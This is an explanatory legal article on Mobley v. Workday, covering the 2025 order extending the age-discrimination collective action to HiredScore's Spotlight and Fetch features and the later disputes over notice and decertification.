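# Mobley v. Workday: the 2025 order extending the case to HiredScore's AI features

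## The lawsuit and the group certified in May 2025

*Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* is a lawsuit in the US federal court for the Northern District of California over software that helps employers sort job applications. Derek Mobley filed it on February 21, 2023, alleging that artificial intelligence in Workday's hiring tools puts applicants aged 40 and over at a disadvantage. He filed alone, but the case is now a group action that older applicants across the country may join. On July 29, 2025, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the group includes people whose applications went through HiredScore, a product Workday acquired after Mobley sued. No court has found that any of the tools discriminates. Workday has asked Lin to break up the group, and she is due to hear that request on March 9, 2027.

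Workday sells personnel software to more than 10,000 organizations. Its Workday Recruiting product handles hiring from the job listing to the new employee's arrival. Someone who clicks on a job ad on LinkedIn may land on a Workday page within the employer's website, create an account there and upload a résumé. *Reply in Support of Plaintiff Derek Mobley's Notice of Motion* (Mobley, 2025) cites a Workday director's figure of 4,775 customers using the product by January 2025.

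### Why Mobley can sue a software vendor

Mobley is an African American man, born in 1974, with a finance degree from Morehouse College and a work history in finance, IT support and customer service. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., 55 minutes after he applied. Hewlett Packard also rejected him for a job whose requirements, he says, matched the contract work he was already doing there. He has anxiety and depression, and he sued for discrimination based on race and disability as well as age.

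Federal discrimination law is aimed at employers and employment agencies, but Workday was not the company declining to hire Mobley. Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him try again. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), dated July 12, let part of the second version go ahead. The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and Lin found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday's tools their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. By contrast, a spreadsheet's maker would not become an agent because an employer used it to filter out everyone over forty, since the spreadsheet has no part in choosing whom to hire. Lin rejected the theory that Workday is an employment agency and dismissed the claims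 of intentional discrimination because Mobley had pleaded no facts suggesting that Workday meant to discriminate. At that stage a judge takes the complaint's factual allegations as true, so the ruling means that Workday *may* be an agent, and Mobley still has to prove that it is.

### What a disparate impact claim requires

That left disparate impact, which is disproportionate harm to a protected group from a practice, whether or not anyone intended it. Mobley brings the age claim under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), the federal law protecting workers and applicants aged 40 and over. He has to show a significant disparity between older applicants and others, identify the specific practice he is challenging, and show that the practice causes the disparity. He argues that the tools cause it in part by learning from biased data, including data about an employer's current employees,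 and so favoring similar applicants.

Lin accepted that a hundred rejections across many industries, some in the middle of the night, made the inference plausible at the complaint stage. A trial would require much more evidence, mainly statistics comparing how the tools treat older and younger applicants. Workday could then argue that any disparity comes from reasonable factors other than age.

The age claim also depends on whether the ADEA lets job applicants, and not just employees, sue for disparate impact. The federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have held that it does not. Lin took the opposite view in a footnote in July 2024 and again in a ruling on March 6, 2026, in which she found the federal employment commission's longstanding reading of the statute persuasive (HR Dive, 2026). Workday then asked for permission to appeal the question immediately to the Ninth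 Circuit, the appeals court above her. She refused, saying that an appeal in the middle of the case would not bring it materially closer to an end, according to Mealey's in *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). If the Ninth Circuit eventually sides with Workday, the age group will have no claim left to pursue.

### Collective actions and the two-step test

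The group is a collective action, which binds only people who choose to join, whereas a class action for damages usually includes every member who does not ask to leave. The ADEA borrows the collective action procedure from the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal wage-and-hour law, which requires each person to file written consent with the court. Someone who has done so is called an opt-in plaintiff.

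An applicant who never hears of the case therefore stays outside it. The time limit on that person's own claim also keeps running until the court receives their consent form, as Mobley (2025) pointed out in *Plaintiff Derek Mobley's Notice of Motion and Motion for Conditional Certification* when he asked for prompt notice. The dispute over which products the case covers also affects who is told about it in time.

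People may sue together only if they are "similarly situated," a phrase the statute leaves undefined. Courts in the Ninth Circuit apply it in two steps, which the appeals court endorsed in *Campbell v. City of Los Angeles* (2018). The first step is preliminary certification, usually early in the case. The judge looks mainly at the complaint, perhaps with a few sworn statements, and asks roughly whether the claimed similarity is plausible. If the judge certifies the group, the only consequence is that notice goes out to people who may want to join. After the two sides have exchanged evidence, the defendant can move for decertification, and the judge then looks much harder at whether the members are similar enough to proceed together. *Campbell* likens this second step to a motion for partial summary judgment, in which a judge tests the evidence before any trial. If the judge decertifies the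 group, each plaintiff has to go on alone.

Under *Campbell*, the members have to be alike in some way that would help resolve their claims. If they are, other differences should not stop them from proceeding as a group, even if they differ in most ways.

Workday argued for a stricter standard at the first step, one that would require Mobley to produce some evidence, because the parties had already spent months exchanging it. Lin declined. She asked how a judge was supposed to set the burden when 20 percent of the evidence was in, or 90 percent, or when the parties disagreed about how much was left. A sliding scale would also reward a defendant for withholding documents until after the ruling, or for negotiating a longer period of discovery beforehand, which she said Workday had done here. Workday has preserved for appeal its broader objection to the two-step method, noting in its brief that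 courts elsewhere have questioned or rejected it.

### The order of May 16, 2025

In February 2025, Mobley asked for certification on the age claim only. He relied on the complaint and sworn statements from four opt-in plaintiffs: Jill Hughes, Vanessa Knight-Bell, Sheilah Johnson-Rocha and Richard Lieb. All four were over 40 and described submitting hundreds of applications and being rejected almost every time, often within hours or at odd times of night.

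Lin granted the motion in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). The group consists of everyone aged 40 or over who, since September 24, 2020, has applied for jobs through Workday's platform and been "denied employment recommendations."

She certified the group because Mobley had substantially alleged a "unified policy," namely the use of Workday's AI recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. Whether that system has a disparate impact on people over forty can be decided for every member at once, on the same evidence. She found the allegation sufficient for notice to go out, but she did not decide whether the system is in fact unified, and she left Workday free to prove later that it is not.

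Membership in the group depends mostly on whether an applicant was "denied an employment recommendation," which Lin defined in three parts. Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application. The result must have been something other than a recommendation to hire. And either that result must have reached the employer or Workday must have rejected the applicant automatically.

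Lin's example was Candidate Skills Match (CSM), a feature of Workday Recruiting that employers can switch on or off. CSM extracts the skills from the job posting and from the applicant's résumé or application, then rates how well they match. The employer sees one of six results: "strong," "good," "fair," "low," "pending" or "unable to score." Lin wrote that an applicant rated "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation. She did not decide whether the same was true of "good" or "fair," and told the parties to try to agree on which results count as a denial.

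Workday's brief gives an example of screening on the employer's own criteria, in which an employer sets the software to reject anyone unwilling to relocate. The software automatically rejects the applicant and sends the email, but the employer chose the rule and no AI assessed the application. By Lin's reasoning, Workday's role here is no different from that of the spreadsheet in her 2024 ruling, and the applicant is outside the group.

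None of the three parts concerns whether the applicant got the job, so someone with a "low" score whom the employer hired anyway would seem to fit the definition. This is consistent with Lin's view that the injury is having to compete on unequal footing. Losing the job is a further harm that matters to damages.

### Workday's objections

In its brief opposing certification, Workday argued first that the group had no members, because its software does not recommend anyone. It said employers can review every application and ignore any AI feature's output. Lin contrasted this with Workday's website, which advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations" (ML is machine learning), and with the company's own description of CSM. Even if the software cannot reject anyone unless the employer participates, she wrote, Mobley's theory is that it takes part in the decision, which a tool can do without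 making the final decision.

The second objection was that there is no single policy when thousands of employers configure the product as they like. The group's definition partly answers this, since it excludes applicants whose employers left the AI features off. But Workday also said that a feature's effect would vary from one employer to the next, for instance with the makeup of each existing workforce. Lin replied that this is true of nearly every large disparate impact case. In a sex discrimination case against Costco, some regions showed no disparity, but the judge still allowed a nationwide analysis because company leadership set the promotion practices. She thought common evidence could also address whether employers' preferences or Workday's algorithms drive any disparity, and she left for the second step any argument that the tools merely carry out what employers want. This is the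 least settled of her answers because it depends on there being one system underneath all those settings, which Mobley had alleged but nobody had yet shown.

Finally, Workday argued that the applicants' histories were too different for them to try one case together, drawing on their depositions. Lieb admitted applying for jobs he was not qualified for "just because they were there." Hughes left dates off her applications whenever she could, and Mobley sometimes omitted his dates of education, which might have hidden his age from any tool. Knight-Bell had gotten a job at Target after applying through Workday.

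Lin answered that qualifications are an element of an intentional discrimination claim but not of this one. A plaintiff who wants a court order stopping the practice also doesn't have to show that he would have got the job. Differences in qualifications may matter to Workday's defenses and to what each person can recover, but she suggested that a trial could decide liability for the group first and each person's damages afterward. Workday had also warned that a pool mixing qualified and unqualified applicants might make statistical proof impossible. Lin wrote that this might be true, but the proof would then fail for everyone at once, so it was not a reason to try the cases separately.

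The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) called the decision important for employers that use AI in hiring because it let applicants proceed collectively even when they sought different roles at different companies that might each use the AI's output differently.

### Two tools in the papers

According to Lin's May 2025 order, the certification papers discussed two tools, CSM and the Workday Assessment Connector. Mobley alleged that the Connector could observe that an employer disfavors members of a protected group and then recommend fewer of them. Workday's lawyers said at the hearing, without offering evidence, that the Connector only connects to AI features made by other companies.

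The certification order does not mention HiredScore, and the dates partly explain why. Mobley filed his amended complaint in February 2024, and in April Workday acquired HiredScore, a recruiting-AI company with its own features for assessing and finding candidates. When Workday opposed certification the following year, it complained in a footnote that Mobley had never named a specific product, and said it would assume he meant Workday Recruiting. It said this was the only product it sold when he filed his complaints that could even arguably be said to use AI. By the time it opposed certification, Workday had owned HiredScore for most of a year.

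Mobley did not want to limit the case to particular products. His reply brief described the target as discriminatory algorithmic decision-making "in all its manifestations" and left the workings of Workday's "product(s)" to discovery. Lin's definition also names no product, although the parties had argued about two tools. It covers applications that "Workday's AI" scored, sorted, ranked or screened, with no list of features and no cutoff for software that Workday might acquire during the period it covers. The parties soon disagreed about whether the definition included HiredScore.

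## Whether HiredScore belongs in the case

On February 26, 2024, six days after Mobley filed his amended complaint, Workday announced that it was buying HiredScore. HiredScore's AI helps large employers sort job applicants and find suitable candidates already in their records. Workday (2024) promised a "combined offering" that would pick out the candidates whose skills and experience best matched an open job and speed up screening. The purchase closed on April 29, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. HiredScore's founder, Athena Karp, stayed on as its general manager within Workday. On August 1, six months before Mobley asked for certification, Workday (2024) announced that customers could get HiredScore's recruiting product through Workday.

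### Spotlight and Fetch

The dispute was about two HiredScore features. Spotlight grades job applicants, and Fetch looks for people who might suit a job but have not applied for it.

Spotlight compares a résumé with the job description and gives the applicant a grade from A to D. In a product manual from July 2026, a year after the ruling, Workday (2026) says that an A candidate meets or exceeds the basic requirements, a B candidate meets them, a C candidate meets some of them, and a D candidate "doesn't meet the basic requirements." Spotlight gives no grade if the applicant sends no résumé or the job has no description. Recruiters can sort and filter applicants by grade, and can change a grade if they give a reason. They advance or reject applicants themselves by clicking a check mark or an x. Workday tells recruiters that someone with a C or D "might still be a great fit," but also that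 grades are the most efficient way to screen.

When an employer opens a position, Fetch searches that employer's applicants from up to the past three years and gives the recruiter a list of up to eight "leads." According to Workday's *How to Use Fetch* (2025), it compares the skills and experience in the job description with each person's latest résumé, past applications and HiredScore profile. The list arrives before people start applying, and the recruiter can email the leads an invitation. The manual also describes Internal Fetch, which recommends current employees; Dynamic Fetch, which lets recruiters adjust the search; and Reverse Fetch, which takes one candidate and suggests up to four other openings. In each case the person still has to apply.

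Spotlight is much closer than Fetch to CSM, the Workday feature that Lin used as her example in May. Spotlight and CSM both rate how well an applicant fits a job and show the employer the result. CSM compares skills, while Spotlight also uses the job title, the locations of the job and the candidate, years of experience, education level and college major, according to the parties' joint letter as quoted by PPC Land.

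### The joint letter of July 16, 2025

The letter asked Lin to settle whether the group included people HiredScore had assessed. Workday wanted to limit the group to those CSM had scored or ranked, HR Dive reported.

One of Workday's arguments was that Mobley's original complaint could not have been about a Workday product that did not yet exist, since Workday bought HiredScore 14 months after he sued. Even the amended complaint came before Workday announced the purchase.

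Workday also called HiredScore "a separate product, built on a wholly separate technology platform." HiredScore can work with any applicant tracking system, the software employers use to keep and process applications, whether that is Workday Recruiting or another company's product. The 2026 manual supports Workday on this point, since it states that HiredScore needs its own license and can exchange information with Workday or another company's system.

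The most serious argument against including HiredScore was that it and CSM use different scoring algorithms. Mobley has to tie any disparity to a specific practice. Statistics showing that CSM rates older applicants lower would not show that Spotlight does too, because a different company built Spotlight and it weighs different information. The two tools could even have opposite effects. A minimum experience requirement might favor older applicants, for example, while a preference for particular college majors might hurt them. Combining the results could hide a disparity in one tool or make it look as though both had one.

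PPC Land quotes only Workday's side of the letter, but the certification papers suggest how the plaintiffs would have answered. Lin's definition named no product, and in May she had asked how the parties should measure the results of "any other features" besides CSM, according to the Northern District of California's certification order. She would have had little reason to ask this if CSM was the only feature that counted.

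Workday's marketing also gave the plaintiffs some support. *HiredScore AI for Recruiting*, a Workday sales datasheet, says the product "works seamlessly with Workday Recruiting." In March 2025, Workday added Fetch to its own software, so recruiters could open it from the page for a particular job. Products that run on separate technology can still be part of the same hiring process, and an applicant who uploads a résumé to a Workday page cannot know which company's software will read it.

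### The order of July 29, 2025

Lin ruled for the plaintiffs in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Re Hiredscore Dispute* (2025). She held that the group includes people whose applications were "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" using HiredScore's AI features. She had used the same four verbs in May. The order is dated July 29, but the summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* dates the ruling July 7.

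Lin rejected the separate-product argument because she considered the features part of "Workday, Inc.'s job application platform," the phrase in the group's definition, PPC Land reported. Workday and Lin seem to have meant different things by "platform." Workday was talking about how the software was built, but the definition is about how a person applied for a job, so it matters less whether two pieces of software share code.

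The date of the purchase did not help Workday either, because the group covers applications from September 24, 2020 "through the present." Livermore Vine, a local news site, quotes Lin as writing that changes to Workday's AI features over time do not put newer ones "outside of the scope of the unified policy substantially alleged." She treated HiredScore as an addition to the AI recommendation system at the center of that policy. If the case covered only the software Workday had on the day Mobley sued, Workday could have shrunk the group by replacing that software. But including a product that another company built goes further than including a new version of CSM, and under Lin's reasoning the products of the next company Workday buys could be included too. She limited her conclusion by saying that it held "at this stage."

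Lin left the argument about algorithms undecided, writing that it was "best addressed at the decertification stage," when she would have evidence about how the tools work. Workday had argued that the differences between the algorithms might require subclasses, which are smaller groups within the case, each with its own representative and evidence. It had also argued that Mobley might be an inadequate representative, since he would be suing on behalf of people assessed by a different tool.

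Waiting meant that Lin might later dismiss some people who had joined the case. Leaving these applicants out could have been riskier for them. Lin had said in May that she could order more rounds of notice if the first one missed people, but under Mobley's account of the time limit, some claims might have expired by then. The parties had not settled whether Mobley's own filing date would count for people who joined later.

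PPC Land described the ruling as an expansion of the lawsuit, while *Workday Can't Shrink Collective Action Alleging AI Hiring Bias* (Elletson, 2025) reported it as a refusal to cut people from the group. The second description fits the reasoning better, since Lin was applying the definition of the group she had already adopted. In practice, though, the case now covered a second set of tools that nobody had discussed when she certified the group.

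Lin did not decide whether HiredScore discriminates against older applicants, or whether Workday would be liable if it does. Mobley still has to prove that employers handed part of their hiring role to these features. In a datasheet on HiredScore, Workday (2026) says that the product does not "automate employment decisions" and that the company tests it for bias. The datasheet also says HiredScore does not produce recommendations unless they are "explainable and logged." That implies that it does produce recommendations, which is hard to reconcile with Workday's 2025 argument that its software recommends nobody.

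### Two invented applicants

The ruling brings HiredScore's features into the case, but each applicant still has to meet Lin's three-part test. Workday's AI must have assessed the applicant, the result must have been something other than a recommendation to hire, and either the result must have been delivered to the employer or the applicant must have been automatically rejected. Lin has not ruled on either of the following cases, so the answers are analysis.

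Suppose that Ruth, who is 55, applies for a purchasing job through an employer's Workday page in 2025. Spotlight gives her a D, and the recruiter sees it. Ruth almost certainly belongs in the group, because the AI scored her application, a D is no more a recommendation than a "low" from CSM, and the employer received the D, even if the recruiter later changed it.

A grade of B would be a harder case. Workday defines a B as meeting the basic requirements, so it could say that Spotlight had endorsed Ruth. She could answer that the B put her behind every applicant with an A. The parties had the same problem with CSM's "good" and "fair" ratings.

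Ruth's case also gets harder if the employer uses HiredScore with another company's applicant system. Spotlight might give her the same D, but she would never have used a Workday page. Since Lin counted HiredScore's features as part of Workday's platform, a literal reading of the definition might still include her. That would be strange, because the definition covers people who applied *using* that platform, and Ruth would have no reason to think she had.

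If Spotlight had graded her in 2022, the grading would fall within the period the group covers but two years before Workday bought HiredScore. It is hard to see how Workday could have been the employer's agent then, unless it took on HiredScore's legal responsibilities in the purchase.

Now suppose that Carl, who is 58, applied to the same employer through Workday in 2024 and did not get the job. A year later the employer opens a similar job. Fetch lists eight past applicants, Carl is not one of them, and he never hears about the opening.

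The AI may not have assessed Carl at all. Fetch may have compared his old application with the new job and selected eight other people instead, in which case it arguably ranked him. But employers can set Fetch to leave out people who live too far away, applied too long ago or are active candidates for another job. If one of those settings removed Carl, the employer's own rule excluded him, and Lin has said that such screening does not count. Carl would have no way to tell which had happened.

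The second part of the test fits Fetch badly. Carl did not get a recommendation, but neither did anyone else outside the eight. If the employer has 10,000 past applicants on file, Fetch leaves out at least 9,992 of them every time it runs, including many who would be hopeless for the job. Being left out is therefore much weaker evidence about Carl than a D is about Ruth. Strictly speaking, Fetch does not recommend *hiring* even the eight people on the list. It only suggests that the recruiter invite them to apply.

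The last part is probably the hardest for Carl. The employer received eight names and no information about him. He could argue that a shortlist implies to the recruiter that everyone else was a worse match. Workday could reply that it sent no result about him, and that it could not have rejected him from a job he never applied for.

Two points favor Carl. Lin described the injury in this case as having to compete on unequal footing, and the people on Fetch's list hear about the job before Carl does. She also listed Fetch with CSM and Spotlight among Workday's AI features in the *Notice of Tentative Ruling* of August 26, 2025 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California). But she listed them to identify which employers had used those features, and she said that the plaintiffs would later have to show that the AI had not recommended them.

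Carl's claim would be stronger if he found the job himself and applied, because Fetch could then help screen out an actual application for that job. According to Workday's manual, recruiters can tick a box in Spotlight to show only the applicants Fetch recommended. If a recruiter did that, Carl's application would be hidden because Fetch had not recommended him.

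## Identifying the employers and notifying applicants

Someone who uploads a résumé to a Workday page usually can't tell whether the employer has turned on the AI features. Membership in the group depends on this, so most of the people Lin wanted to notify couldn't know whether they belonged. Workday could see which customers had turned the features on, but its contracts restricted its access to applicants' data, and it said it couldn't determine their ages.

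### 1.1 billion rejected applications

When Workday opposed certification in early 2025, it told Lin that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period the case covers. It argued that a group drawn from so many applications was too big to notify, that notice could prompt hundreds of millions of people to file claims, and that sending it would amount to soliciting lawsuits.

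The figure counts applications, not people, and someone like Mobley can account for a hundred of them. It also includes applications from people under 40 and applications to employers that never used the AI. In her certification order that May for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin pointed out that the estimate ignored the limits in the group's definition. She also rejected size as a reason to withhold notice. She wrote that the Supreme Court has told judges to police the content of a notice, not the number of people who might respond to it, and that if the group was enormous, it was because the alleged discrimination was widespread.

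She answered Workday's practical objections largely with concessions it had made at the hearing. Workday had acknowledged that it could see which customers had enabled AI features. Its contracts barred it from accessing applicants' personal data except under a court order. With a customer's consent, it could look up an applicant's CSM rating. A graduation year or work history would often allow a fair estimate of an applicant's age. In an age discrimination case against Google, a judge in the same district had told the parties to work out how to use graduation dates this way.

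In May, Lin expected targeted notice, sent directly to people identified in the records. She would consider social media or a message to applicants on Workday's platform only if targeted notice proved impossible, but by the end of August the plan was to use social media.

### Finding HiredScore's customers

Lin's July 29 ruling that HiredScore belonged in the case meant Workday also had to identify the customers that had enabled HiredScore's AI features, HR Dive reported. Lin let Workday leave out a customer only if it could establish that the features had never scored or screened that customer's applicants, so customers with unclear records had to stay on the list.

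The exception would cover an employer that paid for HiredScore but never ran an application through it. An employer whose recruiters ignored Spotlight's grades would not qualify, because the software had still graded the applicants.

Lin gave Workday until August 20 to propose a timeline for this work, not to deliver the list itself. HR Dive misstated what Workday had to supply and later corrected its article.

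### The dispute over the customer list

In a filing on August 20, the plaintiffs proposed showing applicants a list of every employer that had used Workday's services during the period. Each applicant would select those they had applied to. The list would have helped people who had applied for hundreds of jobs over five years and could not remember them all, but it would not have shown which employers used the AI.

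Workday objected that this would be "unfairly prejudicial" to its customers and could hurt its own competitive position, according to HR Dive. A rival could presumably have used the list to find sales leads. The names of employers that had never used the AI would also have appeared in documents for a discrimination lawsuit.

Lin gave the parties a tentative ruling on August 26 so that they could respond at a conference before she decided. HR Dive reported it as though it were final. She issued her actual decision two days later in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025), which differed from the tentative ruling in several ways.

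The basic arrangement was the same in both. Lin accepted that disclosing even the general customer list might harm Workday, so applicants would have to type employers' names from memory. Workday would give a third-party administrator a confidential list of employers that had used its AI features, including CSM, Spotlight and Fetch, and the administrator would check applicants' entries against it.

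Matching takes longer when applicants type company names, because someone has to work out which company each applicant means. In her tentative ruling for the Northern District of California, Lin noted that only Workday had asked for this method. She therefore made Workday pay for the manual matching and split the rest of the administrator's bill between the two sides.

Lin ruled that Workday's list of employers that had used the AI would not be "controlling." The plaintiffs could argue that it had left an employer out, and Lin would decide if the two sides could not agree. If later evidence showed that the list was incomplete, Workday would also have to pay the administrator to recheck the people it had turned away.

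The tentative ruling called for a list of employers that had "enabled" the AI features, while the final order called for those that had "used" them. Lin did not explain the change. Workday can check its own system to see whether a customer has enabled CSM, but use is harder to determine. If an employer leaves CSM on but its recruiters never look at the ratings, that should probably count under the group's definition, which requires only that the result reach the employer. But Workday was drawing up the list, and it could have read "used" more narrowly.

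The final order gave Workday until September 10 to warn customers, if it wanted to, that their names would be on the list. Lin told the parties to discuss a deadline for employers to object and whether the plaintiffs would see the list at all, but she did not decide either matter.

The tentative ruling made the list due on September 10. The final order instead gave Workday seven days after the administrator was hired. It also limited the list to the period ending September 9, 2025, although the group's definition runs "through the present." An applicant whose employer first used the AI in October 2025 could therefore belong to the group and still fail the administrator's check.

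### Ruth and the three stages

Ruth, the invented 55-year-old whose application got a D from Spotlight, almost certainly belongs in the group, but she doesn't know this because only the recruiter saw the grade. The August order set out three stages for someone like her.

An applicant first fills in an online form. She needs to know only that she was old enough to qualify and that she applied through Workday. She lists every employer she has applied to through Workday since September 24, 2020, and answers a questionnaire. She can also agree to let those employers give Workday and the plaintiffs' lawyers everything they have on her applications.

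Next, the administrator checks the employers Ruth named against Workday's list, which includes common misspellings and abbreviations. If Ruth forgot to mention the one that used Spotlight, or if Workday left it off, the administrator tells her that she is not presently eligible. She can ask the plaintiffs' lawyers to raise this with Lin, but she has little to support her request because she cannot see the list. The lawyers cannot check it either unless Lin lets them see it.

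Under the order, the administrator would give the parties a final list of eligible people after the sign-up period closed. The plaintiffs' lawyers would then have 14 days to name anyone they thought the administrator had wrongly excluded, and the parties would have another 14 days to negotiate before taking any names still in dispute to Lin.

If the administrator finds a match, Ruth can join. The plaintiffs' lawyers contact her about the consent form, or she files it herself if she has decided not to use them. The notice says that a judgment may bind her if she joins. It also says that her name will go to the employers she applied to, which might discourage her from joining if she still hopes to work for one of them.

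The plaintiffs were to file all the consent forms together when the sign-up period closed. Lin told the parties to discuss whether Workday would object that some people had joined too late, or whether Mobley's filing date would count for everyone.

In the third stage, the parties ask employers for records of the AI's results for each person who joined. When Lin takes her closer look at the group, the plaintiffs have to prove that Workday's AI did not recommend its members for hire. Ruth's lawyers therefore need to find the record of her D. If the employer has deleted it or refuses to hand it over, they may be able to show only that she applied to a company that used Spotlight. Lin could then dismiss her from the case, even though the administrator had found her eligible.

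People who had already joined had to fill in the same form. If the administrator found no match and they lost any dispute about it, Lin would dismiss them too.

### Why the notice went on social media

The August order required the plaintiffs to advertise the case on social media for 60 days at their own expense, and not on the Workday platform. Lin gave no reasons, but the requirement fits how the plan had changed since May. Targeted notice would have required getting access to applicants' records at a great many employers, estimating each person's age and settling which ratings counted as a denial before contacting anyone. Under the August plan, applicants would come forward first and the parties would look for their records afterward, so the notice had to reach people nobody had identified yet.

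A message on Workday's platform would probably have reached more of the relevant applicants. But applicants use the platform through employers' own websites, so the message would have linked every customer to the lawsuit, including those that had never used the AI. Lin had already kept the customer list private to avoid that sort of harm.

The order required the plaintiffs to pay for notifying the group they wanted to bring together, as plaintiffs usually do. The number of older applicants who heard about the case therefore depended partly on how much Mobley's lawyers could spend on advertising.

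### What happened after August

Lin approved a notice plan on December 2, 2025 (2025 WL 3458887, as cited by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse). On January 14, 2026, McCann (2026) reported in the trade press that the court had authorized notice, in *Workday Faces Landmark Lawsuit Over AI Hiring Feature*. The same day, Rocha (2026) copied the notice's heading into *Workday Collective Action Lawsuit*, an update to an online petition. The notice was addressed to everyone aged 40 or older who had applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020.

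The deadline for joining was March 7, 2026. That is 60 days after January 6, so the plan seems to have kept the 60-day period from August.

It is less clear whether the plan kept the three stages. Under the August order, applicants would get a consent form only after the administrator found a match. But when Mobley's law firms, Wiggins Childs and Winston Cooks (2026), publicized the case that February, they told eligible people to submit opt-in forms at workdaycase.com and did not mention any check on employers. Callaham's Forbes article, *Hiring Discrimination Lawsuit Claiming Ageism*, also described applicants submitting a consent form through the website.

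These accounts suggest that Lin dropped the administrator's check or moved it to after people had joined. They don't prove it, because a press release might easily leave out a screening step or call the first form an opt-in form.

Workday gave the plaintiffs "a customer list" on October 7, 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026). Judge Lin did not specify whether the list named only employers that had used the AI, but she criticized the plaintiffs' lawyers for sending no subpoenas to outside parties in the three months after they received it. Her criticism makes most sense if the list gave them a good idea of which employers to subpoena.

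It is unclear whether an administrator ever received a list, or whether any employer objected to being on one. Workday and the court also do not appear to have published the names, so applicants still cannot look up whether an employer used the AI.

The missing subpoenas mattered because the plaintiffs had repeatedly said they would need evidence from employers to keep the group together. A week before a separate request for class certification was due, they had also asked for six more months to prepare it. Lin wrote that Workday's evidence strongly suggested the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. She acknowledged that both sides had expected some of the work to wait until the notice plan was final, and that some extension would probably be appropriate.

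The lawyers disputed the criticism. They told the court that the AARP Foundation, a charity for older Americans, was among those in "serious discussions" about joining them, Bloomberg Law reported in *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026).

In late April, Mealey's referred to "thousands" of plaintiffs. By November 2026 more than 15,000 people had joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a report on Workday's latest court filings. That is far fewer than the hundreds of millions Workday had warned about, and roughly one person for every 73,000 rejected applications in the company's estimate. The figure includes only people who heard about the case and chose to respond, so it is a poor guide to how many older applicants the AI assessed.

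By Workday's count in its filings, the plaintiffs' sworn statements described applications to 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. Workday has evidently matched at least these employers with its own records.

The numbers do not show whether anyone screened applicants before they joined the case. Someone who had applied to six employers would have passed the August check if just one of them had used the AI. The match would show only that the employer used the AI, not that the AI had assessed that person's application. Workday now argues that there is no evidence of such an assessment for the overwhelming majority of those who joined.

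## Whether tools built by different companies can be judged together

When Lin ruled on HiredScore in July 2025, she put off deciding whether applicants assessed by different algorithms are similar enough to sue together. Workday raised the question again on November 10, 2026, when it opposed the plaintiffs' request for a class action (docket 449) and asked her to decertify the age collective (docket 450).

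The plaintiffs want nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination, while the collective covers only the ADEA claim. Plaintiffs seeking damages for a class generally have to show that the questions its members share outweigh the ones they don't, but *Campbell* does not require this for a collective. Judge Lin could therefore refuse the class action and still keep the age collective, or part of it.

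### Workday's filings of November 2026

According to Bot Mutiny, Workday argues that two different companies built CSM, Spotlight and Fetch and trained them on different data. More than 11,500 organizations use Workday's software, and each customer decides which features to switch on and how to configure them. Recruiters and hiring managers then choose whom to reject, and Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge." It says a court would therefore have to decide job by job whether Workday acted as an employer's agent.

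Workday also says the plaintiffs lack evidence that its AI assessed the overwhelming majority of those who joined, or that anyone suffered an injury traceable to Workday. It says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data they obtained does not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

Finally, Workday says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes in their sworn statements, rejection or silence, for the 112 employers that had enabled one of the three features and the nearly 500 that had not.

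These are Workday's arguments, and Lin has not ruled on them. Bot Mutiny noted that the filings do not establish whether the software scored any particular applicant.

### The plaintiffs' case for staying together

The plaintiffs asked for class certification on September 14, 2026. They repeat the allegation that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, according to the radio station Columbus' BIN 1230, which relayed a Reuters report in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026). Workday disputes the allegation. In March it told HR Dive that its recruiting AI is not trained to use or even identify characteristics like age.

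The plaintiffs say software can infer applicants' age without being given it. Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* (2026) summarizes their theory that years of experience can serve as a proxy for age, just as gaps in employment can for disability.

The plaintiffs' best argument for one group combines these allegations with Lin's earlier reasoning. Workday owns all three features and sells them for much the same purpose, directing recruiters to promising candidates. Every member's claim depends on whether those features put older people at a disadvantage. Much of the evidence about how the features work would come from Workday and be the same for everyone. Under *Campbell*, these similarities could be enough to treat the members as one group.

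### One policy or several

Lin certified the group because Mobley had substantially alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's AI recommendation system. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a law firm's annual review, points out that Lin mostly referred to that system in general terms, without defining it. This did the plaintiffs little harm when she was deciding only whether to send notice. But they eventually have to tie a disparity to a specific practice, and "Workday uses AI to rate applicants" would probably be too general, so they would need something more specific that CSM and the HiredScore features share.

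Training on existing workforces might qualify if Workday did it for all three, but the method would also matter. If Workday pooled information from many employers, older applicants everywhere might face the same bias. If each employer's software was trained on that employer's own staff, it might favor older applicants at a company full of people in their fifties and younger applicants at a company with a young staff. In that case, the plaintiffs' explanation of the harm would support Workday's argument that the harm varies by employer.

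The theory about years of experience has a similar weakness, since Spotlight considers years of experience while CSM compares skills. A list of skills can also reveal someone's age, for instance if it includes software that nobody has taught since the 1990s, but the plaintiffs would have to prove that separately.

Still, having tools from two companies is a reason to divide the group into subclasses, a possibility Workday itself raised in 2025. Everyone CSM rated would still have that tool in common. To break up the group entirely, Workday needs arguments that also apply among people assessed by the same tool.

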